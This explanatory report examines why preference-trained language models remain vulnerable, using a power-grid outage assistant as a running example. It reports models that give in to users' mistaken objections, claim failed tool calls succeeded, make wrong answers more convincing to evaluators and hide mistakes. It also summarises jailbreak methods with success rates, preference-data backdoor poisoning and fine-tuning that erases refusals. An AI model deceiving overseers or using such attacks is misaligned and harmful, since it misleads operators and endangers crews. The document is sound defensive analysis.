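| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.7% | 99.5% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3% | 98.5% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 99.2% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.9% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 gave a response that could help with the harm about once in 19 requests without a system prompt, and about once in 213 with the Claude.ai prompt. A utility that builds its own assistant on the model does not get that prompt automatically, so the system prompt it writes matters. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 also did slightly worse than the older Fable 5, which is a reason to repeat safety tests after an upgrade.

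Anthropic grades these responses strictly. In many of its failures, Fable 5.1 discouraged the harmful act but still included practical details. In one case, it declined to give a drug dose, then described how to make an injection safer. The outage assistant would fail in the same way if it refused to disable a relay but then explained which settings control it.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that in the company's alignment tests, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution applies to refusal tests.

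All these figures come from finished models that went through several kinds of training, so they do not isolate RLHF's contribution. They also measure responses to openly harmful requests. In the smart-grid experiment, models that had refused every direct request complied with a disguised one. The evidence that preference training protects against careless or unskilled users is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protects against determined ones, who can look for a jailbreak.

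### Does RLHF reduce hallucination?

*Data Security in Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), lists RLHF and data augmentation as the main defences against hallucination and bias. The evidence supports this for some kinds of hallucination and contradicts it for others, depending largely on what the people comparing the model's answers can check.

A rater who has the source document can check whether a summary adds information that isn't in it. On tasks with a source document, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The GPT-3 models had none of the new training, so some of the improvement may come from imitating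 the contractors' answers rather than from training on raters' comparisons of outputs.

Answers are much harder to check when they depend on specialist knowledge. For example, a rater might see two answers to the question about line 7. One gives a limit of 950 amperes, and in the other the assistant says it could not find the current limit. A rater without the procedure may well choose the first because it looks more useful. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), a theoretical paper, starts from the observation that reward models often give higher scores to polished, confident answers even when those answers are wrong. It treats this as widely recognised and does not measure it.

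A small bias of this kind could do a lot of damage. Suppose the reference model invents a limit 20% of the time and otherwise replies that it does not know, and the reward model scores the invented limit one unit higher. According to the formula for the optimum, training at β = 0.5 would raise the share of invented limits to about 65%.

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes another cause of the same problem. The training answers may require knowledge the model lacks, so it learns to answer anyway.

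#### Confidence and calibration

A wrong answer is less dangerous if the model signals that it is unsure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on about 80% of the questions where it is 80% confident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that this pattern is general and can occur even while accuracy improves. RLHF can also teach sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answers to agree with the user.

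*Resisting Correction* (2026) found that RLHF improved calibration in the pair of models it tested. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.65 in the base model to 0.28 after RLHF. The result may differ from GPT-4's because this base model was so badly calibrated that it had a lot of room to improve. An average gap of 28 percentage points is still far too large for a reviewer to rely on the model's confidence.

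In the same experiment, the trained model showed a new weakness: it responded less to outside corrections of its confidence when they came in an ordinary conversational question, although it still followed direct commands. If a utility has a separate program that estimates how reliable an answer is, it should show the estimate directly to the reviewer instead of relying on the assistant to pass it on.

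#### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. A wrong answer gets no reward, however convincing it looks. But if "I don't know" also gets no reward, guessing never scores lower than abstaining and sometimes scores higher. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks also have this flaw, so developers who aim for high scores encourage confident guesses.

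*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared models with and without large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long written reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The models with the extra training hallucinated much more on all three benchmarks. Some of them had only been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so reinforcement learning was not the sole cause. All of the models tested are now old.

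A different scoring rule can make abstention worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 0, the model should always guess, and with *c* = 9, it should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this idea to train models to respond to a stated risk threshold. The aim is for false answers to fall towards zero as the threshold rises, without any loss of underlying ability. An operator could then set a strict threshold for equipment limits and a looser one for drafting emails.

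#### What the 2026 models do

Recent results are better but uneven. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, on factual questions in 41 subjects without documents or web search. Its net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.57, slightly below the older Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

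The net score does not show this difference. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and 13% incorrectly, and abstains on the rest, scores 0.57. A model that never abstains and is wrong 21.5% of the time gets the same score. Control-room staff would usually prefer the first model, so an operator should ask for the rate of wrong answers as well as the net score.

In about 4,100 simulated investigations, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Claude models to misreport what files and tool results contained, or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Both improvements matter for an agent that reads outage requests. However, it did worse than other recent Claude models on a test of honesty under pressure, more often contradicting its own earlier answers when the system prompt pushed it to.

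Its successor still has trouble with judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding from a biology exercise that Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated" about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data.

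Preference training could encourage the outage assistant to stay close to a procedure and to report when the search has found nothing. It can't supply the limit for line 7, and it is likely to teach these habits only if the raters can see the procedure.

### Who could judge answers for a control room?

The people who compare answers for general-purpose models are rarely power engineers. Ouyang and colleagues recruited contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and screened them for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text. Anthropic also uses data-work platforms to find raters. Such raters can recognise a rude reply or a request for a weapon, but few could tell whether a switching sequence would leave a substation without protection.

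Suitable raters would include experienced grid operators, protection engineers and the people who write the procedures. Their time is expensive, and many are needed on shift. As a rough illustration, if an expert took ten minutes to rank the answers to one prompt and charged $100 an hour, ranking 33,000 prompts, as many as in InstructGPT's dataset, would cost $550,000. It would take 5,500 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Having a second expert check every ranking would double the time and cost.

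A utility that starts with a model already trained for general use would need far fewer comparisons. At the same rates, 2,000 prompts would take about 333 hours and cost $33,000. A large operator could afford that, but 2,000 prompts would leave many unusual situations uncovered, and emergencies are unusual. The utility would also need a model it can train further, which some commercial providers don't allow.

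Experts will also disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time on everyday tasks. Two operators might reasonably differ over whether to delay an outage, and a vote wouldn't record their reasons. If they disagree because a procedure is unclear, the utility should fix the procedure before training a model on either answer.

Several utilities could share the cost of the dataset through an industry body, but their line limits and local rules differ, and the prompts may reveal confidential details of their networks. Each company would have to remove those details or withhold part of its data. It would also have to control who can submit rankings, since poisoned preferences could train the model to behave unsafely.

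Software can answer some questions without an expert's preference. A power-flow simulation can show whether an outage would overload a line, and a program can compare a quoted limit with the current procedure. The utility can then save its experts for questions that no program can settle, such as whether a warning is clear enough for an operator to act on during a night shift.

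## Why can a preference-trained model still be manipulated?

Preference training makes dangerous answers less likely, but mainly for requests like those used in training. An attacker can word a request so that the training has less effect, or corrupt the training itself. Some weaknesses arise without an attacker, because the people who compare answers sometimes reward the wrong thing.

### Helpfulness competes with refusal

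Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue that these aims can conflict. A user might add harmless-looking instructions to a harmful request, such as how the answer should begin or which phrases it may contain. Following these instructions makes refusing difficult, and once the model has begun a cooperative answer, it tends to continue because a sudden refusal would be unusual text.

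Their other explanation is that a model can handle more kinds of input than its safety training covers. Pretraining includes text in many languages, codes and file formats, while the refusal examples cover far fewer. The model may therefore be able to answer a harmful encoded request but fail to refuse it.

The researchers tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They tried each method once per request and counted any relevant answer as a success, without checking whether it was accurate.

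| Method | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Dictating how the answer begins | 22% | 0% |
| Ruling out the usual refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| Encoding the request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Best combination for that model | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

The content of the added instructions mattered. Replacing the dictated opening with a simple greeting cut success on GPT-4 from 22% to 6%. On 317 new requests, the best combinations succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 89% on Claude.

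Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other methods still worked on every request. Greater ability also made models vulnerable to new attacks. Encoded requests were less effective against GPT-3.5 Turbo than against GPT-4 because GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not understand them.

Persuasion exploits the same conflict without any technical trick. The user gives the model a reason to help, such as research, training or an emergency. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) counts such justifications as a way to strengthen the pull towards helpfulness. They are especially hard to handle in infrastructure, where a protection engineer may have a good reason to ask how to bypass a relay. In Shayoni and colleagues' simulated communications networks, plausible messages such as a fake manager's approval worked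 far more often than blunt commands.

These models are now old, but researchers still use the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* tests it by combining techniques that a model can resist one at a time, and reports that the results support the idea of a gap in coverage. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious, calling the two causes a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for particular failures poorly understood. Wei and colleagues' evidence is also indirect, because they could test the commercial models only from outside.

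Developers can add refusal examples for more languages, formats and situations. Wei and colleagues doubt that more data and larger models alone will be enough, because the conflict between aims is built into the training and new skills keep creating gaps. They recommend safeguards as capable as the model, since a simple filter that cannot decode a message, for example, cannot detect that it is harmful.

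### Refusals can depend on the first few words

A refusal usually begins with a stock phrase. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that training can take a shortcut by making that phrase likely while changing little else. The probability of a harmful answer is the product of two parts:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

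Suppose training cuts the chance that a model starts a harmful answer from 90% to 0.1%, but leaves the chance that it continues once started at 95%. The model then gives a harmful answer about once in 1,000 attempts and looks safe in an ordinary test. But if an attacker can supply the start of the answer, the risk rises to 95%.

One study used versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B without safety training and began each of their answers with a refusal phrase. On 330 harmful requests, this alone reduced the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The study then compared the safety-trained versions with the originals, token by token, on harmful answers and found that most of the difference was in the first few tokens.

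Ordinary training does little to teach the model to stop a harmful answer it has already begun. People who write example answers don't start with dangerous instructions and then refuse. RLHF trains the model on its own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from.

To fix this, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

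| Attack | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding automatically optimised text to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the settings that control randomness | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The repair made Llama only slightly less useful. Its win rate against an older model in a standard comparison fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The optimised text still worked on nearly one request in five after the repair.

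Later work has extended the idea. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and measures how strongly they suppress each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state can show that an answer is harmful even late in the text. The signal is clearest when software inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. A monitor could use this signal to stop an answer partway through, but it would need access to the model's internal values.

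An operator can also reduce the exposure by not letting users write the start of the model's answer. Some providers have let customers do this, for instance to set the answer's format. The outage assistant's users don't need this feature, so the utility should not pass it on to them.

### Raters reward agreement

Sycophancy can cause harm without an attacker, because an honest but mistaken user can trigger it. Suppose a protective relay disconnects line 8, and the operator thinks the relay is faulty. The assistant replies that the readings suggest real damage to the line. The operator objects that the relay has been unreliable before, and the assistant apologises and agrees. If the operator then switches the line back on, the current could injure a repair crew or wreck equipment.

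The operator may also become more confident after getting what looks like a second opinion. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, the operator is right 70% of the time and the assistant, working independently, is right 90% of the time. When they agree, they are right about 95% of the time. If the assistant always adopts the operator's view, they are right only 70% of the time when they agree, but the agreement looks just as reassuring.

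*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found this behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user merely doubted a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least.

The researchers looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's preference data. They used GPT-4 to label the answers on 23 features and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although the raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

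RLHF can magnify a slight preference among raters for agreeable answers, just as it can magnify a preference for confident guesses. If raters choose the agreeable answer 56% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.24 units higher, and fully optimising against that reward at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 11.

The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked the agreeable answers for their persuasiveness.

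In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after its release because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Sycophancy also has sources other than RLHF. Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, and reinforcement learning then increased only some forms of it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version with later training did so to some extent. That training includes imitating example answers as well as preference training.

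Yao and colleagues also found that when the user suggested a different answer, most of the later versions abandoned high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. An operator therefore can't test the assistant's confidence in a diagnosis by suggesting another and seeing whether it changes its answer. The study covered open models, so its rates may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

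In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) examined three proposed kinds of sycophancy that produced very similar text but had clearly different patterns inside the model, so a correction aimed at one pattern could miss the others. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) report that researchers measure sycophancy in at least five ways and have not tested how people perceive the answers. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will not mislead control-room staff by agreeing with them.

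Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more raters' judgements and helping raters check answers. A utility can also have the assistant diagnose the fault from the readings before it sees the operator's theory, so that it cannot simply agree with the operator. The software can keep that first diagnosis on screen if the assistant later changes its answer.

### Training can reward misleading answers

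A model trained for approval may also become better at making wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

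The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model on ratings of similar answers and another on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer.

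| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. A developer who looked only at approval would have thought the models were improving.

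Before RLHF, the model's wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After RLHF, they were more consistent, and the invented evidence in them was more convincing. The model's programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even when they failed many tests in the full set. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the new programs than on the old ones, so they had not become careless.

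The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and experts with unlimited time might have caught more mistakes. But a reviewer approving outages during a busy shift may also have only a few minutes. Wen and colleagues partly remedied the problem by rewarding correctness itself. The models then gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is another reason to have a program check answers wherever possible.

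User feedback creates a further risk because a conversation reveals something about the person who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

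In simulated therapy conversations, a model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded it for doing so, even when they made up only 2% of users. It learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because the tests did not include the situations that triggered the behaviour.

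Ordinary remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful therapy advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the booking data stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model steered users away from booking instead. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed similar harmful behaviour.

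Williams and colleagues simulated all their users and made some of the feedback deliberately unrealistic, so their experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, not how often commercial models behave this way. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o shows that feedback from real users can also make a model's behaviour worse. OpenAI's 2026 reports of models hiding mistakes suggest that concealment is still a problem, although they don't establish that approval-seeking caused it.

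The outage assistant would have a similar problem to the booking assistant if reviewers rated its reports without seeing its tool calls. They might rate a confident report above an admission that the power-flow simulation had failed. The utility should show reviewers the simulation's status and keep satisfaction ratings out of training unless someone has checked the underlying work.

### Poisoned preferences plant hidden behaviour

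An attacker who helps to rate answers can teach a model to be unsafe when a prompt contains a secret trigger word. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who added such a word to harmful prompts and then chose the more harmful answer. The aim was to create a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, in which the model would comply with any harmful request, but only if the prompt contained the trigger.

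Poisoning only 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212 examples, cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Accuracy on normal prompts stayed about the same even with 10% poisoned, so a standard test would not have detected the poisoning.

Getting the backdoor into the finished language model was harder. The attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, because the model writes its own answers during reinforcement learning and the attacker can't choose them. A smaller share was enough when training lasted longer or the attacker targeted a single harmful topic. These figures apply to models with up to 13 billion parameters and to developers who use the same prompts in both training stages.

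Five percent of a large developer's preference data may be thousands of comparisons, but in a utility's set of 2,000 it is 100, which one dishonest expert could supply.

DPO does not use a reward model, but models trained with it can still be manipulated. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs and tested the attack on prompts that were not in the training data. It succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% of the time on a Qwen model. After training, both models favoured the attacker's answer in more than 98% of the poisoned pairs. The attack was weaker on new prompts, perhaps because making one answer more likely than another does not make the model likely to write it.

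Clean preference training sometimes removes a backdoor from an earlier stage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the example answers created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, and DPO on clean data deactivated it. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted in the pretraining data at a poisoning rate of 0.1% worked about as well after DPO and further reinforcement learning as before. At rates of 0.01% or less, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. A utility therefore can't assume that later safety training has removed any backdoor from a model that came from an untrusted source.

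Searching the data for an odd word will not find every trigger. *GREAT* (2025) studies triggers based on the emotional character of a message, which can work even when the message's wording never appeared in the poisoned data. It is safer to record who supplied each comparison, limit how many one person can supply, and have a second expert rate a sample without seeing the first rating.

### Fine-tuning can erase refusals

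Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A utility might do this with outage records and internal terminology, as OATI did for the Californian assistant. The new examples can weaken the developer's safety training even if they contain nothing harmful.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ten other examples that contained no harmful text but taught the model to put obedience first had a similar effect. Common datasets of harmless instructions also weakened refusals, but less.

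The 2024 study of shallow refusals measured this damage on three ordinary tasks and three attacks. It also tested a constrained form of fine-tuning that discourages changes to the first five tokens of an answer. The table gives the share of 330 harmful requests that received a harmful answer, for the ordinary tasks and the most direct attack.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
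|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | – | 1.8% | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |

Training on harmless data badly damaged Llama's safety on two of the three tasks but hardly affected Gemma's, so an operator can't predict the damage from the data alone. The constrained method prevented most of the damage, usually with little loss of performance, though Llama scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% on mathematics. The method protects a model only if whoever trains it chooses to use it or a provider enforces it, so an attacker who has the weights can ignore it.

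Attackers can also design training data to avoid defences that protect only the first few tokens of a response. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an earlier attack in which a model learns from harmless requests to refuse first and then comply. The response still opens with a refusal, so these defences miss the change.

Researchers still disagree about why further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations, including safety training that affects only a small part of the model, and new examples that resemble the original safety data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety as forgetting and adapts methods for teaching a model new tasks without erasing old ones. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found the same problem in models adapted to medicine,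 finance and law. Models adapted to power engineering probably have it too, though none of these experiments used a utility's records.

After every round of fine-tuning, the utility should repeat its refusal tests and compare the results with those of the original model, because the developer's published safety scores no longer apply to the altered model. Retrieval avoids the risk that fine-tuning will weaken refusals because it leaves the weights unchanged, although retrieved documents can also weaken refusals.

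### Can a rare behaviour always be brought back?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a more general reason for doubt. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a prompt can bring back any behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible. They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

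P₋ is a source that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the bad source's share before the model reads a prompt. Preference training makes α small. A prompt then changes the shares according to Bayes' rule:

odds of the bad source = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

Text that the bad source is much more likely to write therefore shifts the model towards that source. Let *d* be the average amount that one such sentence adds to the logarithm of the odds. If α is one in a million and *d* = 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148.

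| Sentences in the prompt | Share of the bad source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 99.8% |

The theorem scores behaviour from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. It assumes that the bad source's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. There is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, where ε is a margin as small as the attacker likes. The prompt needs about this many sentences:

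(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / *d*

With ε = 0.1 and the values above, the result is 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If better training made the behaviour 1,000 times rarer, the attacker would need only about 1.4 more sentences. A protective system prompt also makes the required attack longer, roughly in proportion to the prompt's own length, but does not rule it out.

#### Do the assumptions hold?

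Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. They could not extract a bad source from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used text from that copy as the prompt. The original model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the prediction. The estimate of *d* was about five times as large as for the version without safety training. RLHF may therefore make a bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt, though the researchers leave this as a conjecture.

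α is plausibly above zero, because the exact solution to the RLHF objective never removes an answer that was possible before. But the theorem requires more than a small chance of a bad sentence. The bad source must keep producing bad text after every possible prompt, and must remain clearly different from the good one however long the text becomes. Any model can be written as a mixture, but nobody has shown that real models contain a part with these properties, and the fine-tuned copy was only a stand-in for one.

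The experiments also tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration rather than dangerous technical advice. The theorem guarantees bad behaviour only in the next sentence, and a model that insults someone for one sentence might still fail to produce a correct ten-step procedure. A prompt also can't extract a fact the model never learned, such as a private relay setting.

The proof shows that a suitable prompt exists, but an attacker still has to find it. Using a fine-tuned copy to find it worked for an open model, but this may be harder for a commercial model whose weights are secret. The theorem also assumes the whole prompt reaches the model, so it does not cover systems that block suspicious input first.

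*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies the best result any training method could achieve from a given starting model and reward. It assumes an ideal reward, but raters who favour agreement or miss errors do not provide one.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives a good reason not to treat a very low failure rate on ordinary requests as a limit on what an attacker can achieve, though it does not prove that every deployed model can be made to do anything. The theorem concerns only the text the model produces, so even a successful prompt would not change an operating limit that separate software enforces.

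## How does adversarial training work, and what does it protect against?

Attackers look for inputs that preference training did not cover. In adversarial training, the developer tries to find those inputs first. The protection depends on which attacks the developer considers and whether the search continues as the model improves.

### Training for the worst case

Researchers first developed adversarial training for image classifiers. Its goal is a min-max objective, which means making the worst outcome as mild as possible:

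min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here *x* is an input such as a photograph, *y* is the right answer, and *f*(*x*; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ. The symbol δ stands for a change to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer. The inner "max" is the highest loss that a permitted change can cause for each input, E averages these losses over the training examples, and the outer "min" means that the weights are chosen to make that average as low as possible.

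Suppose one set of weights has an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered photographs and 2.0 on photographs altered in the worst permitted way, while a second set has losses of 0.2 and 0.5. Ordinary training would select the first set because its loss on unaltered photographs is lower. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the altered photographs, so it would select the second set, even though that set performs slightly worse when nobody attacks.

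For images, permitted changes are easy to define. The developer might let each pixel's brightness change by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Few people would notice the difference, so the right answer for a picture of a stop sign is still "stop sign".

No such rule works for language. Changing one digit can turn a limit of 800 amperes into 900, which changes the right answer. An attacker who adds three paragraphs of instructions to an outage request changes far more text, but the right assessment of the outage stays the same. Developers therefore usually define permitted changes by where the attacker can write and what they are trying to achieve. This requires developers to make judgements about real attackers, and the model gets no direct practice against anything the definition leaves out.

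The worst case is also harder to find in text. With an image, the developer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. Words can't change by small amounts, and agents also call tools partway through their work. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these obstacles block this kind of calculation. In practice, developers train the model against the worst attacks they can find. The trained model may resist those attacks well, but the training doesn't prove that it will resist others.

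### Fixed and renewed attacks

The simplest approach is to collect attacks once and train the model on them. The attacks then stay the same while the model changes. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, warn that such collections are small enough for models to overfit quickly, which means they learn the patterns in those attacks without becoming resistant to new ones.

The alternative is to keep searching for attacks that work on the current version of the model. This is closer to the min-max objective, because the inner "max" has to be found again whenever the model's weights change. It also takes much more compute, since the developer has to run the model repeatedly to find which attacks still succeed.

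Training on many successful attacks is not enough to protect a model if they all use the same trick. He and colleagues compared two automated attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small model Qwen3-4B. During the search, PISmith's attacks succeeded 68.75% of the time and RL-Hammer's 33.39%. But when the researchers trained the model on each set separately and tested it against three new kinds of attack, the most effective one succeeded 47.5% of the time after training on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

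The researchers attribute this partly to repetition. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by rewording it. Measures of how different the texts look don't solve this, because two attacks can share a trick but hardly any words. Their method, PIPETTE, records the strategies found so far and gives extra reward for a successful attack that those strategies don't explain.

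### StruQ, SecAlign and Circuit Breakers

StruQ, one of three well-known methods from 2024 that train on fixed data, defends against prompt injection. The application separates the trusted instruction from the untrusted data with reserved markers, and removes any copies of those markers from the data so that an attacker cannot forge a boundary. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction planted in the data. In both cases, the target answer responds only to the trusted instruction.

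For the outage assistant, one training example might be a request whose notes contain a planted instruction to call the outage routine. The target answer would be the assessment the assistant should give without that instruction. Training makes this answer more likely by reducing −log P(target answer | request with the planted instruction).

SecAlign also defends against prompt injection and uses similar inputs, but it pairs each input with two answers: a preferred one that follows the user and a rejected one that follows the planted instruction. The developer trains the model on these pairs with a preference method such as DPO. StruQ only raises the probability of the right answer, while SecAlign also trains the model to avoid the hijacked one. According to He and colleagues, the injections used in both methods had limited variety because they were built from templates or written by hand.

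Circuit Breakers mainly targets jailbreaks. It trains the model on harmful requests with harmful answers, and on ordinary conversations. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. For harmful text, training reduces the cosine similarity between the new model's activations and the original's until the two have little in common, while keeping them close together for ordinary text. If a jailbreak then gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the text tends to become incoherent or stop.

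This is only loosely adversarial training, because the data need not contain any jailbreaks. The method is attractive because the developer has to describe the harmful output but not every way of asking for it. However, a utility would struggle to sort its relay manuals into the two sets, because they are harmful only when an attacker uses them.

All three did well against the attacks in their original tests, but adaptive attacks later got past them far more often.

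### The instruction hierarchy

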